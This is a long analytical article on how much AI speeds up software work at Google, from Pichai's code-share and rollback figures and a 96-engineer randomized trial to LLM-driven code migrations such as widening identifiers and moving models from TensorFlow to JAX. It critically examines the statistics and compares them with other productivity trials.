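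The share of code written by AI would be even less informative if companies used it as a target. An engineer whose manager watches the percentage can raise it by asking an agent for a two-line edit that would have been quicker to type. Semafor reports that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by mid-2026.

### Pichai abandons the percentage

By October 2026, Pichai no longer wanted to give the number. When the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked him to update the old 25% figure, he called it "like meaningless", because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply" (quoted in Dominguez, 2026, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*).

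He has a point. An engineer may describe a change, let an agent draft it, rewrite half of the draft and then ask a second agent to repair a failing test. Any answer to who wrote the result will be somewhat arbitrary. The percentage can also rise by at most a third from 75%, however much the models improve.

But Pichai's objection applies only to very high shares, and even the 25% he announced in 2024 was not good evidence that engineers were working faster. He added at the time that AI "helps our engineers do more and move faster", which may well have been true.

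Pichai's main example of the productivity and quality measures that Google now follows instead was rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change after it has entered the codebase, usually because it broke something. He said rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, and took this as a sign that people were writing code more productively and better. 龙's Chinese report on the same interview, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, adds that "code sales" inside Google rose by 30%. "Sales" is probably a mishearing of "CLs", Google's usual abbreviation for changelists.

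If that guess is right, 30% more changelists and a third fewer rollbacks would mean that the rate of rollbacks per changelist roughly halved (0.67 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.51). One source, however, describes the drop of a third as a drop in the rate. In that case, the number of rollbacks fell by only about 13%, because there were 30% more changelists.

Rollbacks are a better measure than the share of code written by AI, since each one records a problem that somebody had to deal with. But they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and four weeks is a short time to notice them. Agents could also reduce rollbacks without improving the code. If an agent can repair a faulty change in ten minutes, a team may fix it instead of rolling it back, and the fault then isn't counted.

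Pichai's numbers also come from comparing the weeks before and after a launch, without a control group, so novelty could account for part of the improvement.

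## How much faster were engineers in the randomized trial?

In June and July 2024, Paradis and colleagues timed 96 Google engineers on a task and let a random half of them use AI features in the editor. They estimated that AI cut the time on task by 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. AI probably saved time on this task, but 96 people were too few to show whether it saved a lot or a little.

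### How the trial worked

A team independent of the researchers recruited full-time engineers from across Google by email. Participants had to have worked there for at least a year, be proficient in C++, use Cider V as their main editor and have some experience with the kind of code in the task. They filled in a questionnaire about their experience and habits, then spent up to half an hour learning the AI features. After that, the researchers randomly assigned 48 people to use the features and 48 to work without them.

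Offering the training to everyone gave people an extra reason to sign up. It also ensured that the AI group wasn't the only one with recent training. Engineers described their habits before they knew which group they would join, so the assignment can't have influenced their answers.

The AI group switched on three features of Cider V, and the control group switched them off. The features were code completion, Smart Paste (which adapts pasted code) and natural language to code, which proposes an edit from a typed request such as "implement also for days". All three were already available to every engineer who used Cider V.

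In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked freelancers to write a small web server. Google's engineers started from that task and looked for one closer to daily work at Google. They chose logging, which means recording what a product does so that engineers can study it later. Participants received a changelist of ten files and 474 lines that they had never seen. They had to turn it into a service that writes messages from an invented product to Google's internal file storage. This involved searching the monorepo, writing new C++, and changing data structures, build files and tests. The task was complete when all the tests passed. A trial run with eight engineers, half of them using AI, suggested that the task would take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

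The times came from Google's logs, so engineers didn't have to remember or estimate how long they had worked. Each time runs from when an engineer created the study workspace to their last action in the editor, and includes work in related tools such as code search and debuggers. Time spent reading documentation outside these tools may not have been counted.

### How 18 minutes became 21%

Of the 96 engineers, 93 finished the task. The 47 finishers in the AI group took 96 minutes on average, and the 46 in the control group took 114. The AI group therefore took 18 minutes, or 16%, less than the control group.

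Individual times ranged from 4.4 to 271 minutes, so an 18-minute gap between the averages could easily be due to chance. The two averages have standard errors of 9.3 and 8.1 minutes, so their difference has a standard error of √(9.3² + 8.1²), or about 12.3 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42 minutes saved to about 6 minutes lost. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if AI had no effect, is about 0.15.

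Paradis and colleagues compare the logarithms of the times, a common approach when most people take an hour or two and a few take much longer. They don't report a test on the raw minutes. Averaging logarithms measures proportional changes. In an invented example, AI lets one engineer finish in 20 minutes instead of 40 and makes no difference to another who needs 200. The average time falls from 120 minutes to 110, a saving of 8%. On the log scale, the average saving is midway between a halving and no change, or 29%.

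On the log scale, the AI group took about 26% less time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). This is more than 16% because times in the AI group were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 64 minutes against 55. Some people with AI must have finished very quickly while others still took a long time. The 16% figure is more useful for estimating total hours saved, while the log-scale figure better reflects the proportional effect on a typical engineer.

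The 21% comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of AI while holding other differences between engineers constant:

log(time) = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × heavy coder + b₃ × level + b₄ × AI habits + error

"AI" is 1 for the AI group and 0 for the control group. "Heavy coder" is 1 for people who say they spend five or more hours a day on coding activities. "Level" is the engineer's grade at Google, from 3 (early career) to 7 (just below executive). "AI habits" is the number of areas of work, out of 13, in which the engineer uses AI more than once a week.

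A coefficient b multiplies the time by e^b. The estimate for b₁ is −0.24, and 1 − e^(−0.24) is 0.21, so engineers with AI took 21% less time than similar engineers without it. The other analyses give somewhat different estimates.

| Analysis | Coefficient for AI | Change in time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | Not applicable | 16% less | About 0.15 |
| Log time, no adjustment | About −0.3 | About 26% less | 0.038 |
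| Log time, adjusted for use of C++ and experience with logging | −0.30 | 26% less | Below 0.05 |
| Log time, adjusted for the engineer's coding hours, level and AI habits | −0.24 | 21% less | 0.086 |
| Log time, adjusted for all of these | −0.25 | 22% less | Below 0.1 |

Nearly all of the drop from 26% to 21% comes from a chance difference between the groups. In the AI group, 44% of engineers coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. These heavy coders took 32% less time than other engineers (b₂ = −0.38), so the AI group would probably have been faster even without AI. Multiplying the 16-percentage-point gap by 0.38 gives 0.06, the difference between the coefficients −0.30 and −0.24. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with 48 people in each, an imbalance of seven or eight heavy coders isn't unusual.

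The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one to quote, but it's less certain than the word "significantly" in the abstract suggests. The interval for b₁ runs from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40% less time to 3% more. It includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But p-values of 0.038 and 0.086 represent fairly similar evidence, so anyone persuaded by the first has little reason to dismiss the second. Paradis and colleagues chose the adjusted model because it fitted the data best, even though it gave the smallest effect of their log-scale analyses.

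The main problem is that the trial was small. Its standard error was 0.14, so the measured time saving had to be about 24% to be statistically significant. If the true saving were 15%, the trial could reach significance only by overestimating it by chance. Google would have needed around 260 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 21%. A trial of 96 makes more sense if you expect an effect like the 56% that Peng and colleagues had found.

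#### Slips in the paper

The paper's statistics contain a few apparent mistakes. The text gives an average log time of 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the control group. That would make the AI group slower, at about 99 minutes against 74, and contradict every other result in the paper. The two numbers are almost certainly swapped. The paper also gives the overall average of 104.4 minutes a "standard error" of 60.3 minutes, which must be the standard deviation. The actual standard error is about 6 minutes.

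More important, the regressions list all 96 engineers, although three didn't finish the task. An engineer who gives up early looks very fast if the analysis treats the last action in the editor as the end of the task. The shortest time, 4.4 minutes, is hard to believe for a task the designers expected to take at least half an hour, and it may belong to someone who gave up. One such person would move a group's average log time by about 0.06, a quarter of the estimated effect of AI. Paradis and colleagues don't say which group this person was in. The 21% estimate is somewhat too high if it was the AI group and too low if it was the control group.

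### Did some engineers gain more than others?

Paradis and colleagues expected AI to be especially useful to heavy coders, senior engineers and frequent users of AI tools. They tested each idea with an interaction term, which lets the effect of AI differ between groups of engineers. The estimates imply that AI reduced the time heavy coders took by 35%, compared with 13% for everyone else.

That difference could be due to chance. The interaction coefficient is −0.29 with a standard error of 0.29, so a gap this wide would turn up about one time in three even if AI's effect didn't depend on coding hours. The paper calls the hypothesis "partially supported", in part because the model as a whole was significant (p = 0.018). But that p-value is for a test of whether AI, coding hours and their interaction together predict the time at all. It could be low simply because heavy coders are faster with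 or without AI.

In a trial outside Google, Peng and colleagues also found that people who program for more hours a day gained more from AI (p = 0.017). They looked at eight characteristics, so this result alone could be a coincidence, but two trials now point in the same direction. Paradis and colleagues suggest that engineers who spend more time with code may be quicker at checking and editing what AI produces.

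The evidence on seniority is much weaker. Each step up in level went with 15% less time on the task across both groups, with and without AI. The test of whether senior engineers gained more from AI gave a p-value of 0.706, which is almost no evidence that they did. Paradis and colleagues reject that hypothesis in their results, yet in the discussion they write that senior developers "may work *even faster*" with AI, perhaps because the tools can't make up for a lack of skill on complex tasks.

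Other trials suggest the opposite. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, though the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and Cui and colleagues found them among junior and recently hired developers at Microsoft. Google's participants had all worked there for at least a year, so the trial didn't include the newest recruits, who might have had the most to learn from an assistant.

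Frequent AI users didn't clearly gain more either (p = 0.235). Half an hour of training may be enough to learn features this simple, or 48 people per group may be too few to detect an advantage from practice.

### What a lab task leaves out

The trial used one task, in one language, with code that none of the participants had seen before. AI should help more with unfamiliar code, since engineers can accept a plausible line instead of looking up how a library works. A Google engineer who has maintained the same service for years may not need that help. Paradis and colleagues argue that the task resembles what many Google engineers regularly do, but they acknowledge that real work is often more complex and may have no obvious solution. Participants also had clear instructions and tests that showed when they had finished, which most engineers don't have in their daily work.

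The tests also set a low bar for quality. Paradis and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the code, and the engineers' colleagues didn't review it. An engineer usually spends about an hour working on their own code during review. If AI-assisted code took 30% longer at that stage, the 18 minutes saved earlier would be gone. There's no evidence that it did, but the trial wouldn't have shown the extra time.

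Another objection is that the control group had to give up tools they routinely used. People without a tool they rely on may be slower than people who never had it, because they've forgotten a command or keep waiting for a suggestion. This probably wasn't a major problem in the summer of 2024, because participants on average used AI more than once a week in only about three of the 13 areas of work in the questionnaire. And engineers who are used to the features are the right people to study if you want to know what Google would lose by switching them off.

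The participants also knew which group they were in, as in any trial of this kind, and engineers who are keen on AI might have tried harder when they could use it. Paradis and colleagues don't report how many suggestions the AI group accepted, so we can't check whether the people who used the features most also finished fastest.

Google was testing its own product, and Paradis and colleagues say they can't fully rule out bias from this. They explain that people outside Google have no access to the tools, and that intellectual property concerns made it difficult to hand the study to a contractor. Several features of the design reduce the risk, including random assignment, a separate recruitment team and the use of logs to measure time. They also published the non-significant result alongside the significant one, though omitting it might have made the product look better.

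### Why other trials got such different results

Peng and colleagues ran the most similar experiment. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 freelancers through Upwork to write a toy web server in JavaScript, and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot. The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for the 35 who finished without it, so Copilot users needed 56% less time (95% interval 21% to 89%). The interval is wide, and Google's 21% is at its lower end.

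Paradis and colleagues think the difference between the two estimates comes mostly from the participants. They say about half of the freelancers earned less than $10,000 a year, and that the freelancers' coding experience probably varied more than that of Google's engineers. The task may matter just as much. Many tutorials explain how to write a simple web server, and Becker and colleagues point out that Copilot's model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. (Google's models had a similar advantage, though, since Google trained them on a monorepo that must contain plenty of logging code.) The freelancers also earned more for finishing quickly, from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes, which gave them good reason to accept any code that passed the tests.

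Like Google, the experimenters had an interest in the result, since most of them worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Cui and colleagues studied developers at their ordinary jobs. The developers weren't all doing the same task, so the researchers had to count output. The companies randomly chose who got access to Copilot first, but couldn't make anyone use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. After two reminders in February 2023, that share rose to 42.5%.

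The analysis therefore compares developers who were invited with those who weren't, and scales up the difference to allow for those who ignored the invitation. For example, if an invitation raised output by 10% and 40% of the people invited started using the tool, the tool's estimated effect on users would be 10% ÷ 0.4, or 25%. Scaling also magnifies the noise. At the unnamed third company, the estimate is 54% more pull requests, with a standard error of 43 percentage points. Only the estimate for Microsoft is statistically significant on its own. The combined figure of 26% has a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

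Accenture ran another experiment, which it abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%, although Cui and colleagues had to make assumptions about who used Copilot. They found no sign that code quality fell at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a somewhat higher share of pull requests from Copilot users. Their result fits Google's well, but both are so uncertain that the agreement could be partly luck.

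#### The trial that found a slowdown

The 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured is harder to reconcile with Google's result. Its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. If both trials had measured the same effect, a gap as wide as the one between Google's 21% decrease in time and this 19% increase would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The two studies measured different effects, however. Google's engineers worked on code they had never seen, while the open-source developers had on average spent five years on their projects and contributed 1,500 changes to them. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. An expert often knows which line to change, so an assistant can add little except text to read. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its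 code. They also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues write that their results are compatible with large gains in unfamiliar codebases, which is what Google tested.

The two trials also stopped timing at different points. Google's engineers were done when the tests passed, while the open-source developers' time included code review, on projects with strict standards for documentation, style and tests. A tool that quickly produces working code that isn't ready to submit would look good in Google's trial and poor in the other one. This may matter less than familiarity, since Becker and colleagues found little difference in the time developers spent on changes after review.

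The tools also differed, which makes the slowdown more surprising. The open-source developers used Cursor, a commercial AI editor that already included an early agent. They mostly used it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were newer than any model in Google's trial. However, Google's tools had the advantage of being trained on the company's own code.

Becker and colleagues used real tasks and gave every developer some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in developers' speed couldn't skew the comparison. But the tasks varied in difficulty, and the ones with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Developers were 34% slower with AI in the raw averages, and 19% slower after adjusting for their own forecasts of how long each task would take. In Google's trial, everyone did the same task, but the engineers in the two groups weren't evenly matched.

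The open-source developers overestimated the effect of AI, but the freelancers who used Copilot underestimated it. They estimated a productivity gain of 35%, well below what Peng and colleagues measured. The freelancers without Copilot guessed the same 35% on average after watching a one-minute video about it, which suggests that using the tool had taught the others little about how much time it saved.

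### After the arrival of coding agents

The features in Google's trial responded to one keystroke, paste or request at a time. Engineers still had to find the relevant files, run the build, read the errors and decide what to do next. Coding agents can do most of that and are now widely used at Google, so the 21% can't be used to estimate how much time AI saves there today. Paradis and colleagues expected their estimate to become outdated, and called the true effect a "moving target".

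METR has tried to track AI's changing effect on developers' speed outside Google. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its second experiment, which covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but there were only ten of them. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

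Neither estimate is reliable, because the developers chose which tasks to submit. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concludes that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

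The table sets these results next to Google's.

| Trial | Participants and work | AI tools | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers, toy web server | GitHub Copilot | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers, ordinary work | GitHub Copilot | 26% more pull requests (6% to 46% more) |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, unfamiliar logging task | Completion, Smart Paste, natural language to code | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) |
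| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers, own projects | Latest tools, including agents | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers, own projects | Latest tools, including agents | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

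Self-reported gains have grown much more. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants were different people, so both results could be right, but the discrepancy is a reason not to take the threefold figure literally.

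One of METR's proposed solutions is to go back to fixed tasks, as in Google's trial. When the researcher sets the task, developers can't hold the best ones back from the study. People who hate working without AI can still refuse to take part, though, and by 2026 they could be a large share of the engineers you'd most want to study.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is a 1.8-fold speedup, or 45% less time. The pilot had no group without AI, so we don't know how either group would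 have done without it. AI is also probably well suited to tuning a script against a clear measure of speed.

Google's logging task would also suit a current agent well because it has written instructions, examples elsewhere in the monorepo, and tests that show when the work is finished. If Google repeated the trial today, engineers would very likely save much more than 21% of their time on that task, though we couldn't infer much from that about work with vaguer goals.

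The repeat would also need a new definition of time on task. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, answers email for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result (again, invented numbers). The engineer has worked on the task for 25 minutes, 78% less than the control group's 114 minutes. But the code is ready only after 75 minutes, 34% less than the control group's time. In 2024 there was little need to choose between these measures, because work on the task stopped whenever the engineer stopped working on it.

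## How much work do language models save in code migrations?

Google's largest published time savings from AI come from code migrations. Like the logging task in the 2024 trial, these have clear instructions and tests that show when the work is finished. Engineers who widened identifiers in Google's advertising software from 32 to 64 bits estimated that a system built around a language model halved their total time. For narrower pieces of migration work, Google reports savings of 84% to 89%. None of these projects had a control group, and most of the figures are engineers' estimates. A halving is believable, but some of the savings probably come from better searching and automatic testing, which don't need a language model.

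### Why migrations take years

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with an invented online toy shop. The shop gives each toy a number, `toy_id`, stored as a 32-bit integer. The largest such integer is 2,147,483,647, so the shop will run out of identifiers if it adds enough toys. A 64-bit integer can go up to about nine quintillion.

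Changing the definition of `toy_id` means editing one word. Most of the work is updating the other code that stores, passes on or compares a toy's number. One forgotten 32-bit variable can stop the program from compiling or, in some languages, silently corrupt large numbers.

Google Ads has dozens of identifiers like this, for users, merchants, campaigns and so on, and they appear in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files. Google expected a fully manual migration to take hundreds of engineer-years, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025). A few years earlier, developers had needed about two years to migrate a single identifier by hand.

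In that earlier project, they searched for text patterns such as "getToyId" and edited the matches themselves. A text search for `toy_id` also finds unrelated names such as `toy_id_processed`, and it can miss code that needs to change. For example, the toy shop uses the first bit of each number to record whether the toy is new, and the code reads that bit by shifting the number 31 places. In a 64-bit number, the code has to shift it 63 places instead. The old line still compiles, and a search for the identifier doesn't show that the 31 is wrong.

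Other tools apply rules to the code's syntax tree, which is more precise. Google has used them for years on huge but uniform changes. Nikolov and Taneja (2024), in *Accelerating code migrations with AI*, say that such tools reach their limits when a change affects the interfaces between components, or the tests. An engineer has to write a rule for each way of coding the same thing, and thousands of developers have written Google's code in their own styles. In one of the toy shop's tests, the code creates a toy with the number 1 and then checks for a database query containing the text "ToyId = 1". The language model changed both numbers together. A syntax-tree tool treats the query as a string of characters, so an engineer would have had to foresee this case.

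### From one identifier to a reviewed changelist

To migrate `toy_id`, an engineer first gives its definition to Kythe, Google's index of how code in the monorepo refers to other code. Kythe lists every line that reads or sets the identifier, then the code that refers to those lines, and so on up to five steps away. The list is deliberately too long so that it misses as little as possible. The search may still miss some code because it stops at five steps, after which the list grows quickly with few useful results.

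Simple rules then sort the list. A test that sets `toy_id` to −5 certainly needs an update, because −5 fits into 32 bits and the test would pass even if a variable were still 32-bit. The line that declares a method's name is irrelevant. A line that reads `toy_id` in the shop's display code might need a change, so it goes to the model along with the certain cases. Developers review whatever the rules can't sort and record their decisions so that no one has to review the same case again.

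The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code. It receives a whole file, with comments marking lines that may need changing, and a short instruction in English. For Java, the instruction is to make `toy_id` a 64-bit "long", update the code that refers to it, and use values above ten billion in the tests, so that 1 becomes 10,000,000,001. The model doesn't have to edit the marked lines. In one test, three marked lines used the same starting number, so the model changed that number once, further up, and left the three lines alone.

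The system makes three attempts at each file and puts the results through six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. The model has returned a complete answer.
2. The answer changes more than the spacing.
3. A parser can read the new file, and its syntax tree differs from the old one.
4. The model, shown both versions, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The tests pass.

If more than one attempt passes, the system picks one at random. If none does, a developer edits the file by hand.

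The more general toolkit that Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues describe can also repair a failed attempt. Suppose the model makes `toy_id` a long but passes it to a function that still takes a 32-bit number. The build fails, and the toolkit prompts the model to fix the error, giving it the changed files and the error message. The model widens the parameter, and the toolkit rebuilds the code. The toolkit also tries several prompts in parallel, because marking many lines in a file sometimes works worse than marking one.

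A change that passes the tests can still be wrong, since the model has often edited the tests too. For example, if no test covers the code that shifts by 31 places, the mistake passes all six checks. An engineer therefore inspects every change and corrects it where necessary.

Finally, the engineer groups the files into changelists and sends them to the teams that own the code. For very large changes, Google has a tool called Rosie, which can split one change by code owner into thousands of smaller ones, run the tests and request the reviews. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in another migration. The identifier system runs again every night, so developers have a current list of what is left.

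### The estimate from Google Ads

Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues describe their paper as an experience report, "not a research study", and they didn't compare the language model with any other method. In the Ads migration, they found that AI wrote 80% of the code modifications that Google submitted, and that people wrote the rest or edited it from the AI's suggestions. They measured this by comparing the toolkit's first version of each changelist with the version that went into the monorepo. In most cases, an engineer had to undo at least some of the model's changes.

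The 2024 post by Nikolov and Taneja reports that, averaged over several migrations, more than 75% of the AI's character changes reached the monorepo. That figure has a different denominator from the 80%, which is the share of submitted modifications that came from AI.

The engineers who did the Ads migration estimated that it took 50% less total time than a similar migration without a language model. This estimate covers everything from finding the code to reviewing and landing the change (getting it into use), so it's more useful than the saving on the code changes alone, which was higher in every case in the paper.

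The 50% is also exactly the threshold Google had set for success. The engineers may well be right, but we can't tell from a round estimate that matches the target whether the true saving was 40% or 60%. The paper also describes the target inconsistently, in one place as a 50% saving of time and in another as a 50% "acceleration in task completion rate", which would mean only a third less time.

### Thirty-nine migrations by three engineers

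Ziftci, Kim and colleagues report that three developers migrated 39 identifiers in 595 changelists over twelve months. The model alone produced 214 of these changelists (36%), the model and then a developer produced 229 (38%), and developers wrote 152 (26%) without the model. The model therefore generated at least the first draft of 74%.

Google measured the size of the edits as the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version of the code into the next. The edits totaled 93,574 characters, and the model made 69% of them. This share depends heavily on a few big migrations, since three of the 39 identifiers account for two-thirds of all the edited characters. The smallest migration needed 23 characters in one file.

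The 69% is lower than the 80% in the other paper, possibly because it includes changelists that developers wrote entirely by hand. Some of those involved files too long for the model to process at once. In other cases the model only reformatted the code or added comments. It was also weak at Dart, a programming language that made up too little of its training data. Developers also had to step in when tests compared results with stored files that only a special tool could update, or when a team's tests were already failing for other reasons.

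The three developers estimated that the system cut the total time by 50% compared with their previous attempts. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues say that this figure is the developers' perception and that nobody tracked the hours. The developers had given feedback during the system's development, which may have made them more favourable to it. This paper and the experience report describe the same project, so their two estimates of 50% don't confirm each other.

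#### Where the time savings came from

At 200 characters a minute, typing all 93,574 characters would take less than eight hours. Typing the model's share would take about five and a half hours, spread over three people and a year. If the system halved the total time, almost none of the saving can have come from less typing.

This saving must have come from the other parts of the job, such as working out what to change, starting the tests, waiting for them and keeping track of what was left. The model helps with some of this by deciding what each marked line needs, but Kythe finds the lines, ordinary rules sort them, and a script runs the builds and tests every night. The developers preferred the search results to their old text patterns, even for changes they had to make by hand, and called automatic checking a significant improvement.

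Ziftci, Kim and colleagues compare a new system with an old way of working, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the system's components. Google could have isolated the language model's effect by giving some developers the same system without the model for a random selection of identifiers. With 39 identifiers of such different sizes, the result would have been imprecise, but it would have estimated what the model adds.

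The developers' estimate of a twofold improvement is far more plausible than the 78-fold increase calculated from calendar time. One identifier took about two years to migrate by hand, and three people later migrated 39 in one year. These durations are a poor baseline because the identifiers differ enormously in size, Google doesn't say how many people worked on the old migration, and some of those two years went on a careful rollout.

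The estimate may not fully account for reviewers' time, since the changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams and the three developers could hardly know how long each of them spent. This probably matters little, because if each changelist took a reviewer 15 minutes, all 595 would take about 150 hours, or a month's work for one person. The estimate may also leave out the work of building the system, which could be much larger, although other migrations now use the same toolkit.

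For the two identifiers with the most edited characters, the teams that owned the code also had to release the changes slowly and watch for problems, without help from the system.

### Tests, dates and stale experiments

In the other cases that Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues report, Google used the same toolkit for quite different jobs. One group of teams had thousands of test files written for JUnit3, an old version of a Java testing library. A person can easily move a file to JUnit4 by replacing the imports, removing a base class and labelling each test, but the files contained too many special cases for a rule-based tool. In three months, the toolkit migrated 5,359 files and modified more than 149,000 lines. Google submitted about 87% of the AI's code unchanged.

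The paper gives no time saving for this migration. The 87% shows that reviewers corrected little, but they still had to read every file, which would take about 450 hours at five minutes each. Review was the bottleneck, so a faster or cheaper model wouldn't have finished the migration any sooner. Google limited how many changes it generated each week to avoid overwhelming the reviewers.

The 89% figure comes from a third migration, from Joda-Time, an old Java library for dates and times, to Java's standard java.time. Many types have a direct replacement, but others don't, such as Joda's Interval, a stretch of time with a fixed start and end. The model replaces it with a general-purpose range of two instants and has to check that the end point is still excluded. Google can't change the thousands of places that use Joda-Time all at once, so the toolkit inserts conversion functions where migrated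 code meets code that still uses the old library.

The toolkit groups files that depend on each other into clusters and migrates each cluster together to keep the changes consistent. For small clusters, technical leads compared several AI-generated changes with their experience of doing the same work by hand. Google extrapolated from their estimates to a time saving of about 89%, which would make the work about nine times as fast. But the migration was still under way, and very large clusters needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers.

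So the 89% doesn't apply to the migration as a whole. If small clusters made up 40% of the work (an invented share) and AI saved nothing on the rest, the overall saving would be 36%. The paper also describes the 89% as time people would have needed "to do the change", which suggests it leaves out review and rollout.

In the last case, Google used the toolkit to remove code left over from old experiments. Google tests new features by putting them behind flags, or switches, in the code, and the code for a flag often stays long after the experiment has ended. The model was good at finding and deleting this dead code, but had trouble with tests that covered several flags at once, which are hard for people too. The paper doesn't say how large this cleanup was, what share of the changes AI wrote or how much time it saved.

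### A sixfold speedup for machine learning models

By 2026 Google was using teams of coding agents for a harder migration, moving models from TensorFlow to JAX. Both are Google libraries for building machine learning models, but a TensorFlow layer keeps track of its own internal state, while in JAX the programmer has to pass that state explicitly. Even functions that look the same can have different default settings, so a literal translation may run without errors but produce different results. Google has thousands of models to move, and expects that doing so by hand would take hundreds of years of expert work.

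*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides migration between three kinds of agent. A planner uses Kythe to map the model's code dependencies, then writes a plan that starts with the parts that don't depend on unmigrated code. An orchestrator passes a few steps at a time to a coder, which writes the new code, builds it, tests it and fixes what fails. The agents also get "playbooks", written instructions that include examples from finished migrations.

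*Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that Pichai presented the result as a sixfold speedup in a keynote. The result is based on migrating two models. An expert had needed about 16 hours to migrate the first by hand, and an expert needed about two hours to review and fix the agents' version, which is eight times as fast and saves 88% of the time. For the second, the times were about 32 hours and five hours, which is 6.4 times as fast and saves 84%.

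This is a better baseline than memory of earlier projects, because both times are for the same model and for code of equal quality. But the comparison covers only two models, and the times are approximate. If "about two hours" means between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, the first speedup could be from 6.4 to nearly 11 times.

The agents may also have had an advantage on these two models. The team built its YouTube playbook from two models that people had already migrated, one of medium complexity and one very complex. People also migrated the two timed models manually, and one was much more complex than the other. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues don't say whether the two pairs are the same. If they are, the agents' instructions were based partly on the finished migrations, and the speedup for a new model would probably be smaller.

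For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times, or 41% less time. There was little manual work to save, and someone still had to read the AI's code.

#### How complete the new models were

Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues also tested the system on six other YouTube models. For each one, they wrote a checklist of what the new version had to contain, and a Gemini-based judge checked the JAX code against it without seeing the original code. The full system satisfied 82% to 95% of the items for the two small models, 75% to 90% for the medium ones, and 59% to 65% for the large ones. A single agent without a planner, orchestrator or migration playbooks satisfied 9% and 22% on the large models, so the extra structure clearly helped. But a human expert still had a lot to add to the large models, which take people the longest to migrate.

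Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the code is correct, because the checklist mostly measures whether anything is missing. In a stricter test, which Rogers and Ranganathan call mathematical verification, the system searches for the input on which an old layer and its replacement differ most. This is a good way to find errors, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

In the two timed migrations, measurement stopped once the new model was ready to train. Many of the migrated models weren't in use yet, and the team left debugging unstable training and slow responses to future work. Rogers and Ranganathan write that AI can cut several engineer-months of work to a few weeks, but 16 and 32 hours are two and four working days. The months presumably include much more than writing the code. If a migration takes three months, or about 500 hours, saving 27 hours on the code shortens it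 by about 5%. The agents may also save time at the other stages, but Google hasn't published measurements of this.

However, the agents wrote unit tests and the human experts didn't, so the AI versions included more for the same amount of time.

### Sixty thousand packages on Arm

Google's move from x86 to Arm processors is its largest recent migration, and much of the automation in it does not use language models. The two kinds of processor run different instructions, so Google has to compile its software separately for each. Engineers expected these low-level differences to cause most of the trouble. Christopher and colleagues analysed 38,156 changes and found that 84% involved build and release settings, while only 1% adapted code to the new processor.

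Rosie generated 84% of all the changes, many of which just added one line to a settings file. These changes made up only 14% of the edited lines, but most of the remaining lines weren't especially difficult either. Nineteen trivial changes, such as deleting an old tool, accounted for almost a third of all the lines.

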